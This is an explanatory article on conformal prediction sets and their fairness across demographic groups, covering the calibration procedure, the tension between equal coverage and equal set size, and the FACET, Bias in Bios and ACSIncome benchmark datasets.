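# Fairness of conformal prediction sets across demographic groups and occupations

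## Prediction sets, calibration and the data they are tested on

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a case, such as an occupation to a biography or an income bracket to a census record. Most classifiers return only the most probable label, so a user cannot tell a near-certain answer from a guess. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces the single label with a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses beforehand, often 90%. Harder cases tend to get longer lists. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Craig Saunders published the core result in 1999. It holds for any classifier, however accurate, and for data of any distribution.

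The chosen rate is an average over everyone, so a system can meet it and still be unfair. A system that reaches 90% overall may reach only 82% for one demographic group. Another may reach 90% for every group but give some people lists of two labels and others lists of eight. Researchers disagree about which of these inequalities matters more.

### Building a set, step by step

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, holds some labelled data out of training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the procedure as follows.

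1. Take a trained classifier. For a case x it gives every label y a probability, written p(y | x).
2. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in the training. These form the calibration set. A moderate size is about 500.
3. Pick a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly label y fits case x according to the classifier. Compute it for each calibration case, using that case's true label.
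4. Choose an error rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label, and put into the prediction set all those that score at or below q.

The simplest nonconformity score is one minus the label's probability:

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

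A label with probability 0.9 scores 0.1, and one with probability 0.02 scores 0.98. With this score, step 5 keeps every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

Here is the procedure with invented numbers. A recruiting firm wants to sort biographies into five occupations and holds back 19 biographies for calibration. For each one it looks up the probability that the classifier gave to the person's actual occupation and subtracts it from 1. In order, the 19 scores are:

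0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.39, 0.46, 0.52, 0.60, 0.67, 0.74, 0.82, 0.93

With n = 19 and α = 0.1, the rank is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest score is 0.82, so q = 0.82. Now a new biography comes in, and the classifier returns these probabilities:

| Occupation | Probability | Score | At or below 0.82? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.41 | 0.59 | Yes |
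| Physician | 0.33 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Dentist | 0.19 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Professor | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |
| Psychologist | 0.02 | 0.98 | No |

The prediction set is {surgeon, physician, dentist}, with dentist barely included. If the classifier had assigned 0.93 to dentist and spread the remaining 0.07 over the other four occupations, the set would have contained only dentist.

The threshold is the 18th smallest calibration score, even though 90% of 19 is only about 17, because the new biography's true occupation also has a score, which nobody can observe yet. That makes 20 scores in all. If the order of the cases carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it falls at or below the 18th smallest calibration score with probability 18/20, or 90%. Using the 17th would give 85%. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out the standard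 proof in this form, which does not use the classifier's accuracy.

The proof requires the data to be exchangeable, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines as having a joint distribution that doesn't change when the data are shuffled. Independent draws from one fixed population meet this condition. Ten-year-old biographies used for calibration are probably not exchangeable with those of this year's applicants, because people change how they describe their work. If they aren't, the 90% coverage is not guaranteed.

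The calibration set also needs at least nine cases to produce a finite threshold at 90% coverage (α = 0.1). With eight cases, the formula gives 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth smallest score among eight. By convention, the threshold is then set to infinity, so every set contains every label. This minimum is not a problem when one threshold covers the whole population, but it can be when each small group has its own.

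### Other nonconformity scores

This research often uses three more elaborate scores. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) rank the labels from most to least probable and score each label by adding its probability to those of all the labels ranked above it, so physician in the example would score 0.41 + 0.33 = 0.74. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty that grows with each place a label ranks below a chosen cut-off, which discourages large sets. Sorted adaptive prediction sets (SAPS) keep only the highest probability and otherwise use the labels' ranks, on the view that a classifier's small probabilities are unreliable.

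The choice of score affects fairness even when no groups are specified. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple score produces the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. They present APS as a way to avoid this, but the reasoning behind it starts from an ideal classifier whose probabilities are exactly right. If a real classifier's probabilities are wrong for one group, its APS scores will carry that error.

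RAPS and SAPS also have settings to tune. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tuned these settings on a separate portion of the data to make the average set as small as possible. This is common and reasonable, though larger groups have more influence on the average.

### What the guarantee covers

Write X for a new case, Y for its true label and C(X) for its prediction set. The guarantee is then:

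1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 500 calibration cases and α = 0.1, marginal coverage lies between 90% and 90.2%. The upper limit holds if no two scores tie, or if the procedure breaks ties at random. Pooled calibration obtains marginal coverage by using one threshold for everyone.

The probability in the formula averages over the random choice of both the calibration cases and the next case. A firm that calibrates only once uses one threshold, whose long-run coverage may be slightly above or below the target.

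Nor does the formula mention groups. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, show why a shared threshold can treat them differently. Under a threshold q, a group's coverage is the share of its members whose true labels score at or below q:

coverage of group a = P(s(X, Y) ≤ q | G = a)

If the classifier tends to give the true label a lower probability for one group, that label's score will exceed the threshold more often, and the group's prediction sets will leave it out more often. Cresswell and colleagues say this is likely for minority groups with few training examples. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group with 92% coverage and 20% to a group with 82% coverage. Average coverage is 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 82% = 90%, as the guarantee requires, but the sets miss the true label more than twice as often for the smaller group (18%)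 as for the larger one (8%).

The guarantee is even weaker for a single person. Among candidates with similar biographies, sets marked "90%" could contain the true occupation 60% or 99% of the time, but a recruiter will naturally read the label as a 90% probability for the candidate at hand. Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, explain that no method can guarantee 90% coverage at every possible combination of features without further assumptions about how the data arise or which features may occur. Coverage is achievable within a modest number of groups fixed in advance, so most of the fairness research works at that level.

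The coverage guarantee also places no limit on the size of a set. A system that always returned every label would have 100% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a subtler failure in which the scores are random noise. The sets still meet the guarantee, but each one is a random selection of labels. Valid coverage therefore does not show that the sets are useful to anyone, or that they are as useful to one group as to another.

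### Equalized Coverage and Equalized Set Size

Two criteria of fairness have come out of this, one for each kind of inequality. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed Equalized Coverage, the requirement that every group have the same coverage. In their formulation, for every group a:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | G = a) ≥ 1 − α

Taken literally this is only a floor, and one group could sit at 90% while another sat at 97%. Their method also keeps each group close to the floor from above, provided that scores do not tie. Gao and colleagues, in *On the Burden*, put an equals sign in place of the inequality, which is nearer to what the name suggests. In an audit the usual measure is the coverage gap, the largest difference in coverage between any two groups:

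coverage gap = max over groups a, b of | P(Y ∈ C(X) | G = a) − P(Y ∈ C(X) | G = b) |

Romano and colleagues developed equal coverage across groups for numerical predictions, where the prediction set is an interval, such as a range for a student's future grade average. They argue that it informs decision makers honestly. If an algorithm has seen little data on a group, that group's intervals will be wide under equal coverage, revealing the weakness. They wanted to keep this statistical report separate from the policy question of how to respond. They still considered width relevant to fairness, calling intervals with both equal coverage and equal length "a landmark of truly 'fair' treatment" and advising more data collection where lengths differ.

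To obtain equal coverage, a developer can calibrate separately within each group, giving each its own threshold. This is called group-conditional calibration, or Mondrian calibration by group. A practical drawback is that the software needs a person's group as an input to build that person's set. Other schemes set thresholds by label, or by clusters of labels or groups with similar scores.

Cresswell and colleagues proposed the rival criterion, Equalized Set Size, on the strength of trials with human participants. It requires that the average number of labels in a set be the same for every group. With |C(X)| for the number of labels and c for some constant, for every group a:

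E[ |C(X)| | G = a ] = c

The matching measure is the set-size gap, the largest difference in average set size between any two groups. Set size is natural to equalise because users have to deal with it directly. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sets with two labels and sets with eight. Both can be valid at the same coverage level, but a reviewer who must choose one answer has far more work with eight.

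Prediction sets with equal coverage across groups can still differ in size. Zhou and Sesia point out that a classifier may be more accurate for one group than another, in which case the group with lower accuracy needs larger sets to reach the same coverage. Two groups can also have the same average set size but different coverage. For example, both might average three labels, with the true label included 95% of the time for one group and 85% for the other. Returning every possible label for everyone would eliminate both gaps but would be useless, so neither gap means much without the overall set size. Gao and colleagues' equality version of the coverage requirement rules this case out by fixing coverage at exactly 90%. Average set size can also conceal differences in how often people get a definite answer. A group whose sets alternate between one label and five has the same average as a group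 whose sets always have three, but half of the first group's members get a single label.

Both criteria describe the prediction sets, not the decisions people make with them. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such properties procedural. A system can pass a procedural test and still lack what the paper calls substantive fairness, which requires the sets to improve the accuracy of people's decisions by a similar amount for each group, compared with decisions made without the sets.

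### The datasets

Measuring either gap requires cases with a known true label and a recorded group. Three public datasets recur in this work. The table describes the versions prepared by Cresswell and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the classifier's most probable label was correct.

| Dataset | Case | Labels | Groups | Calibration cases | Smallest group among them | Accuracy |
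|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | Photograph of a person | 20 occupations | 4 by age | 4,000 | Older, 299 | 70.0% |
| Bias in Bios | Short biography | 10 occupations | 2 by gender | 10,000 | Women, 4,887 | 78.9% |
| ACSIncome | Census survey record | 10 income brackets | 5 by race | 20,000 | Asian, 1,362 | 31.0% |

FACET, a dataset from Meta, contains 32,000 images showing 50,000 people in 52 classes, with annotators' judgements of each person's apparent age, skin tone and gender presentation (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023). Meta permits its use for evaluation only and forbids training on the annotations. The fairness experiments use only images with one person and one occupation label, drawn from the 20 most common classes, and the classifier predicts which class the person belongs to. "Occupation" is used loosely, since the classes include backpacker and skateboarder as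 well as farmer and hairdresser. The classifier is CLIP, a general model of images and text that was not trained on this task.

The age groups are Younger (apparently under 25), Middle (25 to 65), Older (over 65) and Unknown. Their sizes differ greatly, with 2,144 of the 4,000 calibration images in Middle and 299 in Older. The test set has 1,400 images, of which 91 are in Older. Unknown is an awkward category for a fairness comparison because its members share only the fact that annotators could not determine their age.

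Cresswell and colleagues chose the task because it resembles radiology, where doctors read X-ray images from patients of all ages. A radiologist might receive a list of possible diagnoses with each image. If the lists leave out the true disease more often for older patients, those patients face a higher risk of a missed diagnosis. If the lists are complete but much longer for older patients, the radiologist gets less help with the images that are hard to read. Zhou and Sesia illustrate both problems with simulated patients and six possible diagnoses. In their simulation, there are fewer women than men, and the classifier performs worse for them. For two example women, pooled calibration produced sets that omitted the true diagnosis, while calibrating separately for every combination of the sensitive attributes, which included race, sex and age, produced sets too long to be informative. Photographs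 of guitarists and farmers are only a rough substitute for such cases. Experiments on them can show how a disparity arises, but its size in a hospital would depend on the hospital's own images and classifier.

Cresswell and colleagues used Bias in Bios, which Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019, in a way closer to its intended use. It contains biographies from the web, each labelled with one of 28 occupations and a binary gender that the creators inferred from pronouns. The task is to predict the occupation from the text. Cresswell and colleagues kept ten occupations, including professor, surgeon, dentist, photographer and model, and cut each biography to 400 characters. They left out nurses because that class contained hundreds of near-duplicates. The language model BERT turned each text into numbers, and a simple linear classifier trained on 50,000 biographies used them to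 predict the occupation. The calibration set has 4,887 women and 5,113 men, so an overall shortage of data for one gender is unlikely to explain any gap between them.

The task resembles recruiting, where an agency might forward each applicant's biography to the departments named in its prediction set. If a surgeon's set omits the correct occupation, the application never reaches the surgical department. If the set lists six occupations, the application goes to six departments, none of which has much reason to read it first. Omissions that fall mostly on women show up as a coverage gap, but if women's biographies mostly get long sets, coverage may look perfect and the difference will appear only in the set-size gap.

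ACSIncome is one of the prediction tasks in Folktables, a collection that Frances Ding and colleagues built in 2021 from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Liu and colleagues used 2023 data and a classifier to place each person in one of ten income brackets, the lowest ending at $9,000 and the highest starting at $140,000, based on features such as education, employment and household characteristics. They grouped people by race into five categories: White, Black or African American, Asian, two or more races, and all others. White respondents make up 13,487 of the 20,000 calibration records. Banks and insurers use predictions from this kind of tabular data to make decisions, and a vague estimate of someone's income could lead to extra checks or a more cautious offer. *Tilted Mondrian*, by Gao and colleagues, uses other Folktables tasks, including predicting occupation with groups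 defined by gender, so results reported on Folktables may concern different tasks.

Predicting income is much harder than the other two tasks. The classifier finds the right bracket for only 31% of people, so we should expect large prediction sets for everyone. The brackets also have a natural order, which coverage ignores, so a set that misses a person's true bracket by one step counts as the same failure as one that misses by eight.

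## What theory shows about equal coverage and equal set size

### The case for Equalized Coverage

When Romano and colleagues proposed Equalized Coverage in 2019, researchers already had many fairness criteria for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Some require every group to receive the favourable prediction at the same rate. Others require equal error rates among the people who merit that prediction. Romano and colleagues objected that developers often cannot satisfy these criteria with finite data, that no algorithm can satisfy all of them at once, and that the appropriate one depends on the setting. Tay-Sachs disease, for example, is about 100 times more common in infants of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry than in other infants. Because the disease is so rare among the other infants, an accurate predictor would probably find a smaller share of their cases. Forcing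 the two detection rates to match would make the predictions worse.

These objections led them to propose a criterion for reports of uncertainty instead of one for decisions.

They meet it through group-conditional calibration. The ranking argument behind the ordinary guarantee also works within a group, since a new member's score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores of that group's calibration cases. If group a has n_a such cases and no scores tie, then:

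1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | G = a) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n_a + 1)

For the 299 older people in the FACET calibration set, this puts coverage between 90% and 90.3%, averaged over possible calibration sets. Only the thresholds have to differ between groups, so a developer can still train one model on everyone's data. In Romano and colleagues' case study, a shared model gave shorter intervals than separate models did.

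That case study used the 2016 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which records the health, insurance and medical visits of people in the United States. The sample had 15,656 people, 9,640 of them non-white and 6,016 white. A neural network predicted the logarithm of a score that counts visits to doctors, hospital visits and other use of medical services. Romano and colleagues compared two kinds of interval. Fixed-width intervals have the same length for everyone who shares a threshold. Adaptive intervals start from an estimated low and high value for each person, and calibration then shifts both limits. These are the averages over 40 random splits of the data, with a target of 90%:

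| Interval | Calibration | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Length, non-white | Length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-width | Pooled | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Fixed-width | By group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Adaptive | Pooled | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Adaptive | By group | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

With one threshold, the fixed-width intervals covered white respondents 4.9 percentage points less often, because the network's errors were more spread out for them. Separate thresholds nearly eliminated that gap but opened a gap of 0.41 in length. Without the logarithm (and with one added to every score), the upper limit went from about 18 times the lower limit for everyone to about 15 times for non-white respondents and 23 times for white respondents. The adaptive intervals had almost equal coverage even with a single threshold, but their lengths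 differed by 0.55. Every row of the table has a sizeable gap in either coverage or length. The coverage gap under pooled calibration depends on how well the model predicts each group, so the group with lower coverage need not be the socially disadvantaged one, and here it was white respondents.

Romano and colleagues anticipated the complaint that unequal prediction interval lengths are unfair. They replied that lengths may differ because earlier researchers worked harder to find features that predict outcomes for one group, while another group would need different features. Equalising the lengths would hide this from the people who could correct it.

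The law sometimes bars decision makers from considering the attributes that group thresholds depend on. Romano and colleagues defend using these attributes by quoting an example from criminal justice. Women tend to pose a lower risk of later violence than men with similar records, so a gender-neutral score can overstate women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted gender-specific tools for this reason.

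### Why the guarantee stops at groups

Separate thresholds for each race do nothing about differences within a race. Coverage of 90% for white respondents could combine 95% for the younger two-thirds with 80% for the older third. A patient or job applicant would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage of 1 − α for every exact combination of features under all possible distributions of the data. If no exact combination has a positive probability of recurring, a method with this guarantee must include each label in the set with probability at least 1 − α, whether or not the label is plausible. The average set then contains at least (1 − α)K of the K possible labels, or at least nine of ten occupations at 90%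 coverage.

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, most people with a certain kind of biography are surgeons. The second is identical except that everyone whose biography is extremely close to one particular text is a dentist. If "extremely close" is narrow enough, a calibration set will almost never contain such a person, so the data look the same in both worlds and the method returns the same sets. In the second world, the guarantee requires such a person's set to include "dentist" at least 90% of the time. The set must therefore include "dentist" at least 90% of the time in the first world too, and the same argument applies to every other occupation.

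A worthless rule achieves exactly this minimum by returning every label 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. The result does not apply when the same feature values recur across records. For example, if a record contained only sex and age band, a developer could calibrate on earlier cases with the same sex and age band.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage of 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. One crude way to meet it is to calibrate everyone at 1 − αδ. For 90% coverage in every subgroup of at least 10%, this means 99% coverage overall. Only 1% of people then have sets that miss the true outcome, and even if they all belonged to the same subgroup, they would be at most a tenth of it. However, this makes the sets much larger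 for everyone. The paper proves that, for numerical outcomes and continuous features, no method that meets the guarantee can produce intervals that are essentially shorter on average.

The requirement is so demanding because "every subgroup" includes arbitrary collections of people, even one made up of those whose prediction sets miss the true label. Useful guarantees are possible when the list of subgroups is simple relative to the amount of data. The easiest case is a fixed division of the population, such as men under 25, men from 25 to 35 and so on, where a separate threshold for each group is enough.

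A more general form of such partial guarantees, set out in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026), uses a weighting function h:

E[ h(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0

The term 1{Y ∈ C(X)} equals 1 when the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise. If h is 1 for the members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the formula reduces to exact coverage for that group. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) calls Equalized Coverage "a pragmatic compromise" after the impossibility result. Equalized Coverage requires someone to choose the groups in advance, and a subgroup left off the list has no guarantee of its own.

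### One threshold for two groups

An invented population helps to show what happens between groups. Group E, which is easy for the classifier, makes up 80% of people, and the scores of their true labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Group H, which is harder, makes up the other 20%, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.2. (Some nonconformity scores, such as RAPS, can exceed 1.) A threshold t below 1 therefore covers a share t of group E and t/1.2 of group H. For 90% coverage overall, the pooled threshold must satisfy:

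0.8 × t + 0.2 × t/1.2 = 0.9

The solution is t = 0.931, which covers 93.1% of group E and 77.6% of group H.

Group E is 3.1 percentage points above the target and group H is 12.4 points below it. Weighted by the groups' shares of the population, the excess and the shortfall are both 2.48 points, so they cancel. Gao and colleagues, in *On the Burden*, call this a conservation law. Let p_g be the share of people in group g and ε_g the group's coverage minus the target. Under a pooled threshold:

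Σ p_g ε_g = 0

Overall coverage is the weighted average of the groups' coverages, and the pooled threshold fixes that average at 1 − α, so the groups' weighted deviations from 1 − α sum to zero. This assumes that the calibration set is large enough to locate the threshold precisely and that scores do not tie at the threshold. If they do tie, overall coverage can exceed 1 − α, and the weighted deviations sum to the excess. Breaking ties at random brings the sum back to zero.

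Overall coverage is an average of the groups' coverage, weighted by their shares of the population. With two groups, the smaller one's deviation from that average is therefore larger by the ratio of their shares. If group H were 2% of the population, each point of excess coverage in group E would correspond to a shortfall of 49 points in group H. Whether the smaller group gets too much or too little coverage depends on which group is harder. If the shares in the example were reversed, so that the hard group had 80% of the people, the pooled threshold would be 1.05, which would cover all of the small easy group and 87.5% of the large hard one.

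Gao and colleagues also simulated populations in which four groups made up 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of people. Across four families of score distributions, the smallest group had the largest deviation in all 40 runs once the groups differed enough.

The conservation law describes how the deviations balance and leaves open how large they are. Gao and colleagues bound their size from below using each group's own threshold, q_g, the one that would give that group exactly 90% coverage. In the example these are 0.90 for group E and 1.08 for group H. The bound is:

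SD(ε) ≥ m × SD(q)

Both standard deviations weight the groups by their shares. The factor m is an average of the density of each group's scores between its own threshold and the pooled threshold.

The proof has two steps. First, moving a group from its own threshold to the pooled one changes its coverage by the share of its scores that lie between the two. This share is at least the distance between the thresholds times the lowest density of the group's scores between them. Second, the squared distance from the pooled threshold to the groups' thresholds, averaged over groups, is at least the variance of those thresholds, because the mean of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them.

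In the example, SD(q) is 0.072 and m is 0.86, so the bound is 6.19 percentage points, close to the actual figure of 6.21. The two are close because evenly spread scores have the same density everywhere. The bound can be looser for other distributions. In a simulation with two bell-shaped score distributions, Gao and colleagues found a deviation of 9.7 points, compared with a bound of 8.5.

The bound assumes that each group's scores have a continuous distribution with no gaps between the thresholds. If nobody in a group had a score between 0.90 and 0.93, moving the threshold within that range would not change the group's coverage. The bound is zero when all groups have the same q_g, the score below which 90% of a group's scores lie, even if their distributions differ elsewhere. Two groups could have the same 90% quantile but different 80% quantiles, and a pooled threshold would then give them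 equal coverage at a 90% target but not at an 80% target. More calibration data does not reduce the deviation, because the deviation comes from the population itself. A classifier that works better for the harder group can reduce it.

### Equal coverage against equal set size

The natural remedy is to use the separate thresholds of 0.90 and 1.08. Their effect on set size depends on how many labels fall under each threshold. Suppose that at threshold t the average set has 1 + t labels for group E and 1.2 + t for group H. These formulas are assumptions, but it is reasonable to expect larger sets for group H at the same threshold, since a classifier that is unsure about a group will usually give moderate scores to more labels. The table compares three ways of calibrating.

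| Calibration | Threshold, E | Threshold, H | Coverage, E | Coverage, H | Average size, E | Average size, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.931 | 0.931 | 93.1% | 77.6% | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| Equal coverage | 0.90 | 1.08 | 90% | 90% | 1.90 | 2.28 |
| Equal size | 0.95 | 0.75 | 95% | 62.5% | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The pooled threshold lies between equal coverage and equal set size on both the set-size gap and the coverage gap. Compared with the pooled threshold, equal coverage widens the set-size gap from 0.20 to 0.38 labels. Equal set size widens the coverage gap from 15.5 to 32.5 percentage points and lowers overall coverage to 88.5%. Raising the common set size to 1.97 labels would restore 90% coverage overall, but coverage would be 96.6% for group E and 63.8% for group H.

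Cresswell and colleagues argued informally that there is a trade-off between equal coverage and equal set size. They reasoned that, with a fixed classifier and score, the only way to cover a hard group more often is to put more labels in its sets. Gao and colleagues later formalized this argument in two theorems, one for each direction of the trade-off.

The result for the move to equal coverage depends on the assumption that a group which needs a higher threshold already has larger sets than the reference group when both use the reference group's threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.90 gives group H 0.20 more labels on average than group E. Raising group H's threshold to 1.08 can only add labels to its sets, so the final gap must be at least 0.20.

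When the groups move to equal set size, the common size must lie strictly between their sizes under equal coverage, here 1.90 labels for group E and 2.28 for group H. Cutting group H's sets from 2.28 to 1.95 labels means lowering its threshold by 0.33. Its scores have a density of 1/1.2, so its coverage falls by 0.33/1.2, or 27.5 percentage points. Group E's sets grow by 0.05 labels and its coverage rises by 5 points, which makes the coverage gap 32.5 points. In general, the theorem gives a lower bound on this gap, provided that scores have a positive density over the range each threshold crosses and that set size does not change infinitely fast there.

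Gao and colleagues also bound how far each group's average set size moves when a developer replaces the pooled threshold with a separate one for each group. The gap between the groups' averages could still shrink.

### When the conflict disappears

With one threshold per group and coverage fixed at 90%, equal coverage and equal set size both hold only if the groups' average set sizes happen to match at their own thresholds. This could occur with a classifier that is confidently wrong about group H, giving a high probability to one incorrect occupation and very little to the rest. Few labels would then pass the threshold, and the true one would often be missing. If group H's average size were 0.82 + t instead of 1.2 + t, its sets under the pooled threshold would be smaller than group E's (1.75 labels against 1.93) and would include the true occupation less often. Separate thresholds would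 give both groups 90% coverage and an average of 1.90 labels. This pattern is worth checking for before assuming that the two kinds of fairness must conflict.

Giving up the exact 90% target is another way to equalize both coverage and set size. In the original example, both groups have 100% coverage when their sets average 2.40 labels. Everyone gets longer sets, including group H, whose sets averaged 2.28 labels at 90% coverage.

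The theorems also apply only to rules that compare a fixed score with a threshold. Suppose there are ten possible labels, and the software replaces a random 4.75% of group E's sets with the full list of ten. If it also lowers group E's threshold to 0.895, the group's coverage stays at 90% and its average set size rises to 2.28, the same as group H's, so both criteria hold exactly. But group H is no better off, and some of group E's sets are now useless. Few people would call this fair, which suggests that neither criterion is a sufficient goal by itself.

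How much these theoretical results matter depends on how different the groups are. On Bias in Bios, Gao and colleagues measured a typical coverage deviation of only 0.15 percentage points under pooled calibration.

### The parallel with risk scores

Gao and colleagues compare their result with two well-known theorems about risk scores. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied tools that classify defendants as likely or unlikely to reoffend. For each group, four quantities are tied together:

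PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and π is the group's base rate, the share of all its members who reoffend. TPR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Suppose the tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders in both groups, so TPR/FPR is 3.5. If half of one group reoffends and a fifth of the other does, PPV is 78% in the first group and 47% in the second. Because the base rates differ, equal error rates give the two groups different PPVs.

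Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2017), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions: a score of 30% means a 30% risk in every group, people who go on to reoffend have the same average score in every group, and people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in every group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

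Romano and colleagues cited both theorems as a reason to look for a different kind of criterion. Equalized Coverage avoids the conflict between error rates and the meaning of a score, but another conflict arises when set size counts as part of fairness.

The conflict in the risk-score theorems, though, comes from a difference in how often the outcome occurs, which no improvement to the model can remove short of perfect prediction, whereas in conformal prediction it comes from a difference in score thresholds, which depends on the classifier and the score as well as on the people. Equal coverage and equal set size can conflict for two groups with the same mix of occupations because the classifier had few training examples from one of them, and better training data might then resolve the conflict. Chouldechova's identity also holds for any classifier for which the ratios exist, while the theorems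 of Gao and colleagues depend on their assumptions about set sizes.

### Other criteria

Equalized Coverage can hide differences among people with the same true label. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*, found an example in the Adult dataset of incomes. Intervals built for Equalized Coverage contained the true income less often for low-income women than for men in the same bracket. Their alternative, equal opportunity of coverage, compares only people with the same label:

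P(Y ∈ C(X) | G = a, Y = y) = P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) for every group a and label y

Coverage over the whole population must still reach 1 − α. For biographies, the criterion requires sets to contain "surgeon" as often for female surgeons as for male surgeons. It does not require equal coverage for surgeons and dentists, and it does not limit set size, although Wang and colleagues' method is designed to keep intervals narrow.

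Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that this criterion and Equalized Coverage can never both hold when groups have different mixes of labels and coverage varies by label. This is correct for two labels, because each group's coverage is then a weighted average of the same two unequal numbers, so a different mix gives a different average. With three or more labels there are exceptions. Suppose that coverage for three labels is 80%, 90% and 100% in both groups. A group divided equally among the labels has 90% coverage, and so does a group divided 40%, 20% and 40%, so both criteria hold even though the mixes differ.

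Demographic parity, in contrast, disregards the true label. Cohen, Denis and Hebiri (2025), in *Set to Be Fair*, extend it to prediction sets by requiring each label to appear equally often for every group:

P(k ∈ C(X) | G = a) = P(k ∈ C(X)) for every group a and label k

The average size of a set is the sum of these probabilities over all labels, so demographic parity implies Equalized Set Size. Demographic parity is the stronger condition, because two groups' sets can have the same average size but contain different occupations. That could matter in recruiting if women's sets tended to include "model" where men's included "photographer".

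The weakness of demographic parity is that it permits any difference in coverage between groups. If 10% of male applicants and 5% of female applicants were surgeons, "surgeon" would still have to appear equally often in both groups' sets. The sets would then either omit the label for more male surgeons or include it for more women who are not surgeons. Cohen and colleagues derive the rule with the lowest overall error for a given average set size. It uses a separate probability threshold for each combination of label and group. Because the fairness condition does not involve true labels, a developer can enforce it with unlabelled data. The rule fixes the average set size in advance instead of the coverage rate, so it does not guarantee 90% coverage.

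These criteria have a common structure, and Aditya Vadlamani and colleagues built a method around it in *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025). According to Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, the framework adapts standard group criteria to conformal prediction and does not need to know a new person's group. Criteria of this kind compare how often a label enters the sets of different groups:

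P(k ∈ C(X) | G = a, B) = P(k ∈ C(X) | G = b, B)

B is the extra condition that the criterion imposes. With no condition, the formula is demographic parity. If B is the condition that the true label is k, the formula is equal opportunity of coverage. The stricter equalized odds criterion requires equality for every possible true label, so it also limits differences in how often wrong labels appear. Average set sizes can still differ under equalized odds if the groups have different mixes of labels. The user of a general method still has to decide which condition is fair for the task.

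Davut Emre Tasar (2025), in *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-off*, considers systems with two labels that refer some cases to a person. If the system decides alone only when the set contains exactly one label, the deferral gap is:

deferral gap = max over groups a, b of | P(|C(X)| ≠ 1 | G = a) − P(|C(X)| ≠ 1 | G = b) |

With two labels and no empty sets, the average set size is one plus the deferral rate. Equal deferral is then the same requirement as Equalized Set Size, so it conflicts with equal coverage under the same conditions. With more labels, groups can have equal deferral rates but different average set sizes, because a set of two labels and a set of eight both count as one deferral. The deferral rate also doesn't measure whether the person who takes over the case decides correctly.

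All of these criteria compare groups. Counterfactual fairness instead compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person who has a different gender or race. Guldogan and colleagues require each label to be equally likely to enter the set in either case:

P(y ∈ C(X_a, a) | G = a, U = u) = P(y ∈ C(X_b, b) | G = a, U = u)

U stands for the background factors that stay fixed, and X_b for the features the person would have had as a member of group b. The method computes a label's score for every version of the person, combines the scores (by taking their mean, for example) and calibrates the result with one threshold. Every version of the person gets the same prediction set because the combined scores are the same.

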